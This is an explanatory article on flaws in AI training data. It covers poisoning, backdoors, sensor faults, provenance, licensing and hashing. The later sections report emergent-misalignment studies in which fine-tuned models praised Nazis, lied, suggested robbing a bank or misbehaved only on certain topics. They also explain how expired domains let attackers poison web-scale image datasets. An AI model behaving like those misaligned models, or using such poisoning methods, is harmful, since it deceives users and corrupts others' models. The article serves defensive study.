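# Data quality problems in AI training data: poisoned, spiked, uncalibrated, unknown-source and false or harmful data

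## What training data does to a model, and five ways it goes wrong

Training data is the collection of examples from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns, such as sentences, photographs, medical scans or thermometer readings. In machine learning, a developer supplies examples rather than writing rules as in ordinary software, and a training program adjusts the model until its outputs match the examples. A fault in the examples therefore becomes a fault in the model, and nobody will find it by reading the code.

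Some of these faults are accidents, such as a thermometer that reads two degrees high, and others are sabotage. They need different checks because of how a training program uses an example.

### How training works

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as adjusting those strengths, called weights. The weights, plus a constant for each unit, are the model's *parameters*. A large model has billions of them.

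Training goes round a loop, which *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who do not program, lays out in plain terms. The program takes a small batch of examples and runs them through the model. It compares the outputs with the right answers and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model was. Then it works out the *gradient*, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. It moves each parameter a little the other way and takes the next batch. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, writes the step as

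W ← W − η ∂L/∂W

where W is the weights, L the loss, and η (the learning rate) a small number that sets the size of the step. The textbook's demonstration network has only 20 units in its middle layer and still takes 100,000 of these steps.

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next word at each point in a document, whether or not the document is true.

Developers usually train models in stages. *Pretraining* exposes the model to billions or trillions of general examples over weeks or months. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on smaller, selected sets. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of fine-tuning a general model on radiological images. Developers may also have people rate the model's answers and train on the ratings. Bad data can enter at any of these stages.

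A model with a low loss on its training examples may still do badly on new ones. It can fit the training examples so closely that it handles new ones worse, which is called *overfitting*. To check for this, developers hold some data back. *Neural Networks as Linear Regression* (2026), an introduction for statisticians, describes the usual split into a training part, a validation part for choosing between designs, and a test part for the final evaluation. In the astronomy textbook's demonstration, the program computes the test loss at every step but never uses it to change a weight. However, developers often take the test part from the same collection as the training part, so any fault that runs through the whole collection is in the test data too.

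### Why changed data moves the answer

*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) puts the aim of training as a minimisation. Take the squared error on each of the N training examples, average it, and look for the parameters that make the average smallest:

L = (1/N) × Σ (prediction − answer)²

In practice the steps lead to a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves, though another setting may have a lower loss. Either way, the data defines the loss, so different data puts the minimum in a different place.

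A model with a single parameter, w, makes this easy to see. Suppose it predicts that a room is always w degrees. The minimum for this model is always the average of the readings, so ten readings of 20 °C put it at w = 20, with a loss of zero. If one reading is corrupted to 120 °C, the minimum moves to 30, a temperature that appears in none of the readings. The best loss the model can reach is then 900, which is high enough to show that something is wrong.

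Suppose instead that the thermometer reads two degrees high all day. All ten readings are 22, so the loss has its minimum at 22, where it is again zero. The loss on held-out readings from the same thermometer is also zero, so the model's two-degree error doesn't show up in either loss.

Collecting more data would not help, because a constant error never averages out. In guidance for organisations that use AI, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its partner agencies quote the same distinction, that random error "balances out on the average" while bias distorts the result systematically.

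Large networks add a complication. If a share ε of the data is bad, the loss splits into two terms:

L = (1 − ε) × L(good data) + ε × L(bad data)

The one-parameter model has to compromise between the terms, but a network with billions of parameters may not have to. If the bad examples all contain some odd phrase that the good ones lack, the network can keep both terms low by learning to answer wrongly when the phrase is present and normally when it is absent. A test on ordinary inputs would then not reveal the problem.

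### Five kinds of bad data

*Poisoned data* is data that someone adds or alters on purpose to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts poisoning by the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to make the model worse for everybody, to get a wrong answer on a few chosen inputs, or to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. For example, Gmail's spam filter kept learning from the mail it received, so around 2016 attackers sent it millions of emails to try to mis-train it and get later malicious mail through.

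*Spiked data* has no single settled meaning. People sometimes use it for data that has been tampered with, which is poisoning, but two other senses matter for training. For sensor readings, *Sensor Network Data Faults and Their Detection Using Bayesian Methods* (Ni, 2008) defines a spike as a change much faster than expected that lasts at least a few readings. Ni calls a single stray value an outlier, though many engineers use "spike" for both. A chest strap that slips during a run can produce a spike, with the logged heart rate climbing from 140 beats a minute to 210 and back within seconds. Some sudden changes are real, and Ni notes that a steep jump in light levels is often not a fault.

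A *loss spike* is a sudden jump in the loss partway through training a language model. A garbled page of repeated symbols can cause one because the model predicts it badly, which produces a large gradient and so a large change to the parameters in one step. A learning rate that is too high can cause the same jump, so a loss spike is a reason to inspect the batch but doesn't prove that the batch was bad.

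*Uncalibrated data* consists of sensor readings that nobody has checked and corrected against a known reference. Think of a bathroom scale. If it always shows two kilos too many, it has what Ni calls an offset fault. If it shows 1.1 kilos for every real kilo, it has a gain fault, and if the error changes as the spring ages, a drift fault. Ni observes that such faults lower accuracy without necessarily lowering precision, and the scale shows why: it gives the same wrong weight every morning, which looks like reliability. (Machine-learning researchers also call a model "calibrated" when its stated probabilities come true as often as they should. That is a separate matter.)

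*Unknown-source data* is data whose *provenance*, the record of where it came from, who handled it and what they changed, is missing or cannot be checked. For example, a former colleague might leave behind a spreadsheet with a column headed "distance" and nothing to show whether the figures are in miles or kilometres. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Risk Atlas*, IBM's catalogue of AI risks, that without a way to verify the data's origin, there is no guarantee that it still matches the original or that it can be used lawfully.

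The last kind is false or harmful content, which the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* divides into three types according to whether the information is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. *Misinformation* is false but shared without meaning harm, as when a neighbour recommends a useless cold remedy in good faith. *Disinformation* is false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm. *Malinformation* is genuine information shared to cause harm, as when someone posts a former partner's medical records.

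*Mining Disinformation and Fake News* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of disinformation from 2013, when a message on the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account falsely reported that an explosion had injured Barack Obama, wiping out $130 billion in stock value within minutes. The paper also points out that one type can become another. A lie becomes misinformation when readers believe it and repost it, and satire becomes disinformation when someone deliberately passes it off as news. The label therefore depends on who shares the sentence and why. A training program receives only the sentence, and the loss falls when the model reproduces it, regardless of who wrote it or why.

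| Kind of data | Did someone intend the fault? | Is it visible in a single item? | What does the trained model do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned | Yes | Sometimes; a careful attacker makes each item look ordinary | Gets worse overall, errs on a few chosen inputs, or behaves normally until a trigger appears |
| Spiked | Usually not | Sensor spikes show only beside neighbouring readings; a garbled passage may be obvious | Shifts its predictions towards the extreme values; after a loss spike, may lose some of what it had learned |
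| Uncalibrated | No | No; each reading looks plausible without a reference | Reproduces the instrument's error and still scores well on readings from that instrument |
| Unknown-source | Not necessarily | The gap in the record is visible; what it conceals is not | Anything from nothing unusual to any other row of this table |
| Misinformation, disinformation, malinformation | Misinformation no, the other two yes | Only to someone able to check the claim; malinformation passes a fact-check | Repeats false claims as fact, or reveals private details |

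According to *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025), a 2024 review by Jakubik and colleagues also lists wrong labels and incomplete or biased coverage as data problems, and attributes many failures of deployed systems to how people collected and curated the data rather than to the model's design.

### Where the kinds overlap

The same item can belong in several rows. Disinformation planted for a model to learn also counts as poisoned data, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners treat it that way. Data from an unknown source lacks a record of its origin, so it may come from a bad sensor, a liar or an attacker, or it may be perfectly good.

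Poisoned data can even look like a calibration fault. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators regularly retrain on new readings because the plant's normal signals drift over time. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor, so the detector learns to accept the signals of a later attack.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and five partner bodies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published the best-known official guidance on AI data security. It groups the risks differently, into the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (NSA, 2025). The supply chain group covers most problems with unknown sources. *Data drift* means that the inputs to a working system have come to differ from its training data, as when a supplier switches a field from miles to kilometres;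 Ni's sensor drift is one possible cause. The agencies also put missing documentation, accidental duplicates and statistical bias in the malicious group, though these need not be malicious.

The agencies' rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attack. This is a reasonable first guess for attacks that damage the whole model, but targeted poisoning and backdoors can leave overall performance almost unchanged, so steady accuracy does not rule them out.

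### The order of checks

Someone deciding whether a dataset is fit to train on can save work by taking the checks in a sensible order.

1. Judge which faults matter. This depends on the *dose*, meaning the number or share of bad examples, and on what the model is for. A stray false sentence matters less to a grammar checker than to a medical adviser.
2. Trace the source. A solid record can settle some later questions cheaply, and a missing one shows where to look hardest. Part of this step is to ask whether another AI model wrote the text.
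3. Check the measurements, calibration before spikes. A gain fault multiplies every change in the readings, so it can make ordinary movement look like a spike or shrink a real spike until it looks ordinary.
4. Check the claims for falsehood, and separately for true material that someone shared to do harm.
5. Look for poison. Many screening methods hunt for unusual items, and they work better once broken sensors and junk text no longer crowd the list of suspects.
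6. Test the trained model on held-out data from a different source than the training set, and search for hidden triggers. Some faults show only in the model's behaviour.
7. Repair what the tests turn up, either by removing the bad data and training again or by correcting the finished model, and then run the tests once more.

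## How much bad data a model tolerates

Every large dataset contains faults, and fixing them costs money, so the first step is to decide which are worth fixing. The share of bad examples is a poor guide on its own. Language models trained on text that was one-fifth gibberish lost almost no performance, while 6,000 wrong answers about car maintenance were enough to make a chatbot recommend crime. It also helps to know whether the errors all push the model in the same direction, and whether something in the input marks where they occur.

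### Random, systematic and conditional errors

*Random errors* go in different directions, so they partly cancel. In the one-parameter model of room temperature, if each reading is off by about 2 °C, sometimes high and sometimes low, the average that the model learns from N readings is off by about 2/√N °C, or 0.2 °C with 100 readings and 0.02 °C with 10,000. Collecting more data therefore reduces the error, as using cleaner data would, and is often cheaper.

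*Systematic errors* all lean the same way, like those of the thermometer that always reads high, and the model learns them as if they were true. Suppose each reading has a random scatter σ, and a share ε of them are also wrong by the same amount b. The model's expected squared error is then roughly

σ²/N + (εb)²

If a quarter of 10,000 readings come from a thermometer that reads 2 °C high, and the random scatter has a standard deviation of 2 °C, the scatter contributes 0.0004 °C² to the mean squared error of the average and the faulty thermometer contributes 0.25 °C². Buying steadier thermometers would barely reduce the error, whereas recalibrating the faulty one would remove nearly all of it.

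*Conditional errors* occur only for certain inputs. Suppose the thermometer hangs above a radiator and reads 2 °C high only when the heating is on. The one-parameter model learns a small overall bias from this. A model that also receives whether the heating is on, and has a parameter for it, will be right when the heating is off and 2 °C too high when it is on. If the heating is on in 5% of the test cases, the average error is only 0.1 °C, and a tester who looks at averages will probably pass the model.

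The same distinction applies to labels. If a random fifth of the dog photographs in a dataset are mislabeled "wolf", most photographs in any group of similar ones still have the label "dog", and the model's best guess is still right. If the same number of mistakes all fall on huskies, the model learns to label huskies as wolves.

### Cleaning experiments on tables

Before large language models, researchers mostly studied these questions on tables, such as customer records or house sales. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) tested 15 standard algorithms on nine datasets that they damaged in six ways, by increasing amounts. In the classification tasks, replacing up to 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones lowered most algorithms' F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, by no more than 10%.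 Performance collapsed when the share of correct labels fell to one divided by the number of classes (half, for a yes-or-no question). At that point the right label no longer outnumbers each wrong one, and the models did worse than guessing based only on how common each class was.

How well unbiased noise cancels depends on the algorithm. When Budach and colleagues added it to the prices in a table of about 15,000 used cars, linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation, performed almost as well as before. Decision trees got much worse, probably because a tree can make a rule for a handful of cars, too few for the noise to cancel. Linear regression also got worse on a table of 1,460 houses with 79 columns, because it had so few rows per column.

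Their results also suggest checking the test set first. Mislabeling another 20% of the test data made a model look up to about 10% worse than it was. When they added wrong labels to both the training and test data, scores fell, then rose again past a certain error rate, presumably because the wrong labels in the two sets had begun to match.

Real errors are often less random than those researchers inject, so Li, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *CleanML*, applied automatic cleaning tools to 14 real datasets, most of which had naturally occurring errors. They trained seven kinds of model with and without the cleaning, on 20 random splits of each dataset, and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant.

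| Fault | What the tools did | Helped | No significant difference | Harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing values | Filled in a guess instead of deleting the row | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | Corrected suspect labels | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | Replaced them with a more typical value | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent spellings | Merged the variants | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | Deleted all but one copy | 11% | 67% | 22% |

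Removing duplicates did harm twice as often as it helped, because the tools also deleted rows that weren't duplicates. The more aggressive of the two detectors did harm in 34% of cases. Removing rows that matched on a column that should be unique, such as a customer number, did harm in 11%.

The figure for wrong labels flatters the cleaning of training data, since most of the gain came from correcting the test set. Cleaning only the training labels helped in 19% of cases and harmed in 22%. (Most of these wrong labels were ones that Li and colleagues had injected themselves, by flipping 5% of the labels in a class or across the whole set.)

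The results varied widely between datasets. Filling in missing values helped in 86% of the trials on a US census table and in 6% of those on a table of Airbnb listings. These averages therefore can't show whether a particular dataset needs cleaning.

### Junk text in pretraining

Language models are far larger than the models in those studies and can often keep junk separate from everything else. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested the kind of gibberish that decoding errors leave in web text. The researchers took 8 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), mixed in 1%, 5% or 20% of random tokens, and trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. Adding 5% noise raised the loss on clean text by 0.2%, and 20% noise raised it by about 1%.

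The loss rises so little because the model can identify gibberish from its first few random tokens. It can then make useless predictions in those passages and normal ones everywhere else. Ordinary text doesn't begin with random tokens, so the useless predictions almost never occur in use.

A model whose loss rises only slightly can still do worse on later tasks. Ru and colleagues also tried 5% noise from a narrow band of the vocabulary. That model had a lower loss on clean text than the model with ordinary random noise, yet it did worse on four text-sorting tasks when they built a simple linear classifier on top of it. It averaged 69.8% correct, against 71.2% for the model that saw no noise. With a small neural network as the classifier, the gap disappeared, and the models with ordinary random noise showed almost no drop with either classifier. The evidence of harm to later tasks comes from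 one type of noise and one type of classifier.

Most web text that developers throw away is low-quality rather than random. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether removing it helps. They sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered copies that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version for progressively longer, and compared the lowest loss reached with each version on held-out text.

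A model with 15 million parameters did better on four of the five filtered copies than on the unfiltered text, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five, given enough training. Mohri and colleagues then added worse data, web pages with the words in random order. The 330-million-parameter model did better with these pages than without them in every mixture except the largest, which held eight times as much shuffled text as real text. They suggest that the model can still learn from a shuffled page because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together on it. The advantage disappeared when they measured the loss on only the first word of each document, where nothing yet shows whether the page is shuffled.

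Filtering still makes sense for now, because the training needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text grows quickly with the size of the collection. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook a standard filtered version after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to the archive's 240 trillion tokens and estimate that the crossover would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give for the largest training runs.

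Nor does the result extend to wrong answers. They expect that a model which sees "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it, at any size. Their paper includes a simple model of when a filter helps in such a case. Suppose a share p of the training examples that bear on a question have the right answer, and the filter keeps a share a of the right ones and a share c of the wrong ones. The right share after filtering is

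pa / (pa + (1 − p)c)

which is higher than p only if c is smaller than a. If 90% of the examples are right, and the filter keeps half of the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones, the right share rises to about 98%. A filter that keeps 2% of both leaves it at 90% and discards nearly all the text. Filters for English, for repetition or for common words don't check facts, so there is little reason to expect them to raise the share much.

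### Narrow faults with wide effects

Pretraining dilutes bad data far more than fine-tuning does, and bad data in a fine-tuning set can change model behaviour that seems unrelated to it.

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the same didn't happen with secure code, or with insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The teaching control suggests that the apparent reason for writing the code matters, because the code was still insecure.

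In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate models on each set of answers, asked them 44 test questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The wrong answers caused misalignment in every field and the correct ones in none. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch by skimming the data.

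They propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Strengthening such a character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning set more probable, which lowers the loss, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. In support, Wang and colleagues found an internal signal that was stronger in all the misaligned models, which they named the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them misbehave less. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as an open question, because researchers have supported rival explanations with different models and data.

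Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data in a training set of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with insecure code it appeared only at 75%. The toxic persona signal rose substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of incorrect data in code, finance, health and law. Their abstract reports that 10–25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance, but their results section contradicts this by describing the effect of the same proportions as insignificant. Their plots are clearer on misalignment, which rises noticeably only above 75% incorrect data in finance, health and law, and does not rise noticeably in code.

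A model that shows no misalignment after a low dose of bad data can still be misaligned on other prompts, though. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. On the usual test questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, a later model, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. They then asked the same questions but told the models to write their answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code. GPT-4.1 also failed this kind of test after fine-tuning on the teaching examples, which had looked harmless in the original study.

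The same team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. Diluting the bad data had made the misalignment depend on the topic of the prompt instead of appearing generally.

Not every model reacts this way. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a coding model with 32 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment in 2 of 12 models, mostly at the largest sizes. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where half of each fine-tuning set was ordinary chat, one of six small models became significantly misaligned, in 18% of its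 answers. The paper didn't test prompts that resembled the training data, so the other five may have been misaligned only on those. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. For instance, models seemed to recover quickly after a little training on good examples, but most of that recovery disappeared once the good and bad answers were similar in length.

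### Running a dose experiment

A team can measure its model's tolerance by training the model several times with different amounts of bad data and plotting quality against the amount. For example, a company with 20,000 answered customer emails could do this if it suspects that some of the answers are wrong.

1. Estimate the real dose. Staff check a random 2,000 emails and find 160 wrong answers, or 8%.
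2. Build training sets that differ only in the fault. The team picks 500 of the checked emails, including the 160 with wrong answers, and writes a correct answer for each of those. It then makes five versions of the set, with 0, 20, 40, 80 and 160 wrong answers (0%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%). The version with none is the *matched control*. Doses above the real one make a weak trend easier to see.
3. Keep the right and wrong answers alike in length and style, or the experiment may measure those instead.
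4. Train at least three models per version, changing only the random starting conditions. That makes 15 short runs, and the spread within each version shows how much of a difference is luck.
5. Test every model on hand-checked emails from outside the 500, on emails that resemble the faulty ones, and on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tracks general ability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

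If the average score with 8% wrong answers is within a point of the control, and runs of the same version also differ by a point, that evidence doesn't justify cleaning up the wrong answers. But if most of them are about refunds, and the score on refund questions drops from 90 to 60, the company should fix the refund answers and leave the rest.

The control determines what the experiment can show. Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-4o with no fine-tuning as their 100%-correct point, so any harm from fine-tuning itself appears in their curves as harm from bad data. A matched control avoids this, but it can't show whether to filter, because filtering also shrinks the dataset. To test filtering, the team needs one more version with the 160 wrong answers removed and not replaced. Mohri and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered text in this way.

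### When small models mislead

Teams usually run dose experiments, which vary the amount of bad data, on smaller models than the one they plan to build, so the results can overstate or understate the harm to the larger model. Junk text, for example, does more harm to a small model than to a large one. The 15-million-parameter model in the filtering study had to use the same few parameters for good and bad text, while larger models could keep the two separate.

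Conditional errors may affect large models more than small ones, because a large model has the spare capacity to learn a separate rule for the cases where the errors occur, such as fishing trips. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right that emergent misalignment appears mostly at the largest sizes, finding none in a small model is weak evidence that a large one won't show it. Results for systematic errors should carry over best from small models to large ones, because nothing in the data contradicts the error and a model of any size will fit it.

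The percentage of bad data that one model tolerates may not hold for a model of a different size. Researchers have planted a backdoor in models of very different sizes using about 250 documents, so for some faults the number of bad documents matters more than their share of the training data.

A sensible precaution is to run the experiment at two or three model sizes to see how the harm changes with size. If it grows, the small-model figure probably underestimates the harm to the full model. Fine-tuning runs are short enough that a team can often skip the extrapolation and test the doses on the model it intends to use.

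## Establishing where the data came from

The dose experiments in the last section require an estimate of how much of a dataset is bad, which is easier to make when someone knows the data's history. If 3,000 of a company's 20,000 answered emails came from a contractor who never saw the refund policy, staff can check those first. In a provenance check, staff fill the gaps in that history and then make sure nobody can change the data unnoticed.

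### What to write down

Suppose a team wants to train a bird-identification app on 50,000 captioned photographs from a dataset-sharing site. The person who uploaded them probably didn't take them. A university project might have collected them from a birdwatching forum and cropped them, and a hobbyist might then have added the captions. The team has to trace the photographs back to the forum and find out who made each version, when, on what terms and with what changes.

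*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a minimum for companies that train large models. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that they record the sources, collection method and licence of every component of the data, the filtering and deduplication they applied, and the exact versions that went into training. They should also log who approved any exception for a particular source. For the bird photographs, a smaller record would do:

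| Entry | Example | Why it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original source | Members of a birdwatching forum | The team can ask the forum and compare with the originals |
| Licence | Non-commercial use only, with credit to the photographer | A paid app may not use them without further permission |
| Collection date | March to June 2021 | Winter visitors will be scarce, so the app may fail on them |
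| Changes | Cropped in 2022, captions added in 2024 | Wrong captions probably entered at the second step |
| Hash | A short code computed from the files | Shows whether a later copy is the same |
| Signer | The hobbyist, for the 2024 version | Shows who approved that version |

The date also limits what the data can contain. For example, captions from 2021 can't include unlabelled text from a chatbot released later. If nobody recorded the date, the publication date can stand in for it, but it only shows that the data is no newer than that.

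### Tracing the licence

The label on a sharing site is a poor guide to a dataset's licence. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence mentioned on the sites GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, in the accompanying paper and in any larger collection that included the dataset. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, so a licence for the accompanying code didn't count, and a Hugging Face label counted only if the creators had put it there. Where a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest terms.

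The sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After tracing, the share without a licence fell to about 30%, so most of the datasets listed without a licence did have one.

Existing licence labels were often wrong. On Hugging Face, 462 of the datasets were labelled as allowing commercial use. Tracing confirmed 176 of those labels. The annotators could find no licence for another 164 datasets, and the remaining 122 were restricted to non-commercial or academic use. Mahari and colleagues think people often copied the licence from the code. Their headline figure, that Hugging Face labels were too permissive for 27% of datasets, is harder to interpret because it also includes restricted datasets for which the site listed no licence.

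Some of the restrictions are open to dispute. Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. The terms forbid using output from OpenAI's models to build competing models, but they are a contract and may not bind someone who got the text from a third party.

Later audits show little improvement. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected details of 364,917 Hugging Face datasets in April 2025. Their licence breakdown covers only 90,469 of them, presumably because the rest declared no licence. They also traced licences from datasets to the models trained on them, and found that non-commercial terms carried over in only 20.7% of cases. The other cases may not all be breaches, since US courts decide case by case whether training on copyrighted material is fair use.

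A dataset with a correct licence label may still lack the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined the files of 1,015 datasets labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These licences allow almost any use, provided that anyone who redistributes the work keeps the licence text and copyright notice. The full text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets, and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2% of the software applications in the study. Later users can't pass on a text and notice they never received, so the licence may not cover them.

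For the bird photographs, the team should therefore look for the licence text in the files and, if it is missing, ask the forum. They should save a dated copy of what they find, because creators sometimes change a licence after release.

### What an unknown origin costs

A team that doesn't know where its data came from can't judge how the data might be biased. If nobody knows when a set of bird photographs was taken, a lack of winter birds could mean that the birds are rare or that few of the photographs were taken in winter. Developers often lose this information when they repackage one another's data. Mahari and colleagues had volunteers read roughly 500 papers to recover the sources of their datasets, but 7% of the datasets still drew on unidentified web pages.

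Harmful data is also hard to follow up when its source is unknown. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, Amazon scanned its AI training data in 2025 and reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Amazon removed the images before training. But it had obtained the data from outside sources and said it didn't have the details investigators need about where the images came from. Fallon McNulty, who runs the center's tipline, called the reports "inactionable" because staff couldn't trace the images or get them taken down.

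The number of reports overstates the number of illegal images. Riana Pfefferkorn notes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon filed 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025, all automatic matches against a database of known images. Amazon says that it set the matching threshold loosely and that a high percentage were false alarms. Even if only a few of the matches are real, a developer needs to know which website or seller supplied them in order to check everything else from that source.

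The third problem is legal. A team that can't say who made the data can't show that it has permission to use it, even if the data is good.

### Fixing the content with a hash

After reviewing the data, the team needs a way to detect later changes. It can use a *hash*, a short code computed from the content, because changing the content changes the code.

A toy hash of three thermometer readings, 20, 21 and 19, multiplies the first by 1, the second by 2 and the third by 3, and adds the results to get 119. It then divides by 97 and keeps the remainder, 22. If someone changes the last reading to 18, the total becomes 116 and the remainder 19, which no longer matches. However, a forger could easily substitute the readings 22, 20 and 19, which also give 119, without changing the hash.

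A *cryptographic* hash mixes its input so thoroughly that, in practice, nobody should be able to find a different file with the same hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The team hashes every file at the time of review, stores the list, and hashes the files again before training. If the hashes match, the files are identical.

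An attacker who can change both the data and the stored hashes can make them match again. A *digital signature* guards against this. The reviewer combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly these files, so it doesn't help if an attacker has stolen the key.

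The NSA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and their partner agencies build their advice on these tools. They recommend that

- the supplier signs the original data, and anyone who changes it signs the new version;
- the organisation stores a lasting change, such as cropping a photograph, as a new entry with a note of what changed;
- a signed log records every change, and nobody can edit or delete past entries;
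- staff check the database's certificate before each training run and, if it fails, stop the run and audit the data.

The agencies allow for deleting material that is no longer relevant. They also recommend signature methods that a future quantum computer shouldn't be able to break.

### Datasets that change after review

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately. The maintainer may have reviewed the pictures in 2021, but a user who downloads them in 2023 gets whatever is at those addresses then.

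*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could tamper with a dataset that lists the web addresses of images, with captions, instead of storing the images. This is called *split-view poisoning*. If a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it once it expires, and every address in the dataset under that name then leads to the buyer's server. The buyer can't alter the captions but can send any picture to the next person who downloads the dataset.

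At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. That is about 40,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. New datasets have this problem too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

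To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They answered requests with only an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they intended. The 1,000 images needed suitable captions, and the researchers budgeted $1,000 for the domains, so the $60 figure is the price of controlling some images, not of this attack.

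They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. They compared the pictures in an older dataset of 3.3 million images with the originals and looked for domains that had changed owner. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a reseller who was showing adverts.

Maintainers can defend against planted images by publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image, so that the download program can discard any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now have these hashes, including LAION-400M, and a popular download program can check them. A dataset's other filters may or may not remove planted images.

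The check also rejects many harmless changes, because websites often resize and recompress pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded about 62% of the images still available. A *perceptual hash*, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter a harmful picture until it passes.

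Published hashes help only if people check them. Two older face datasets included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one script per dataset that could verify them. Three large datasets released after their study had no image hashes.

### Data that was wrong from the start

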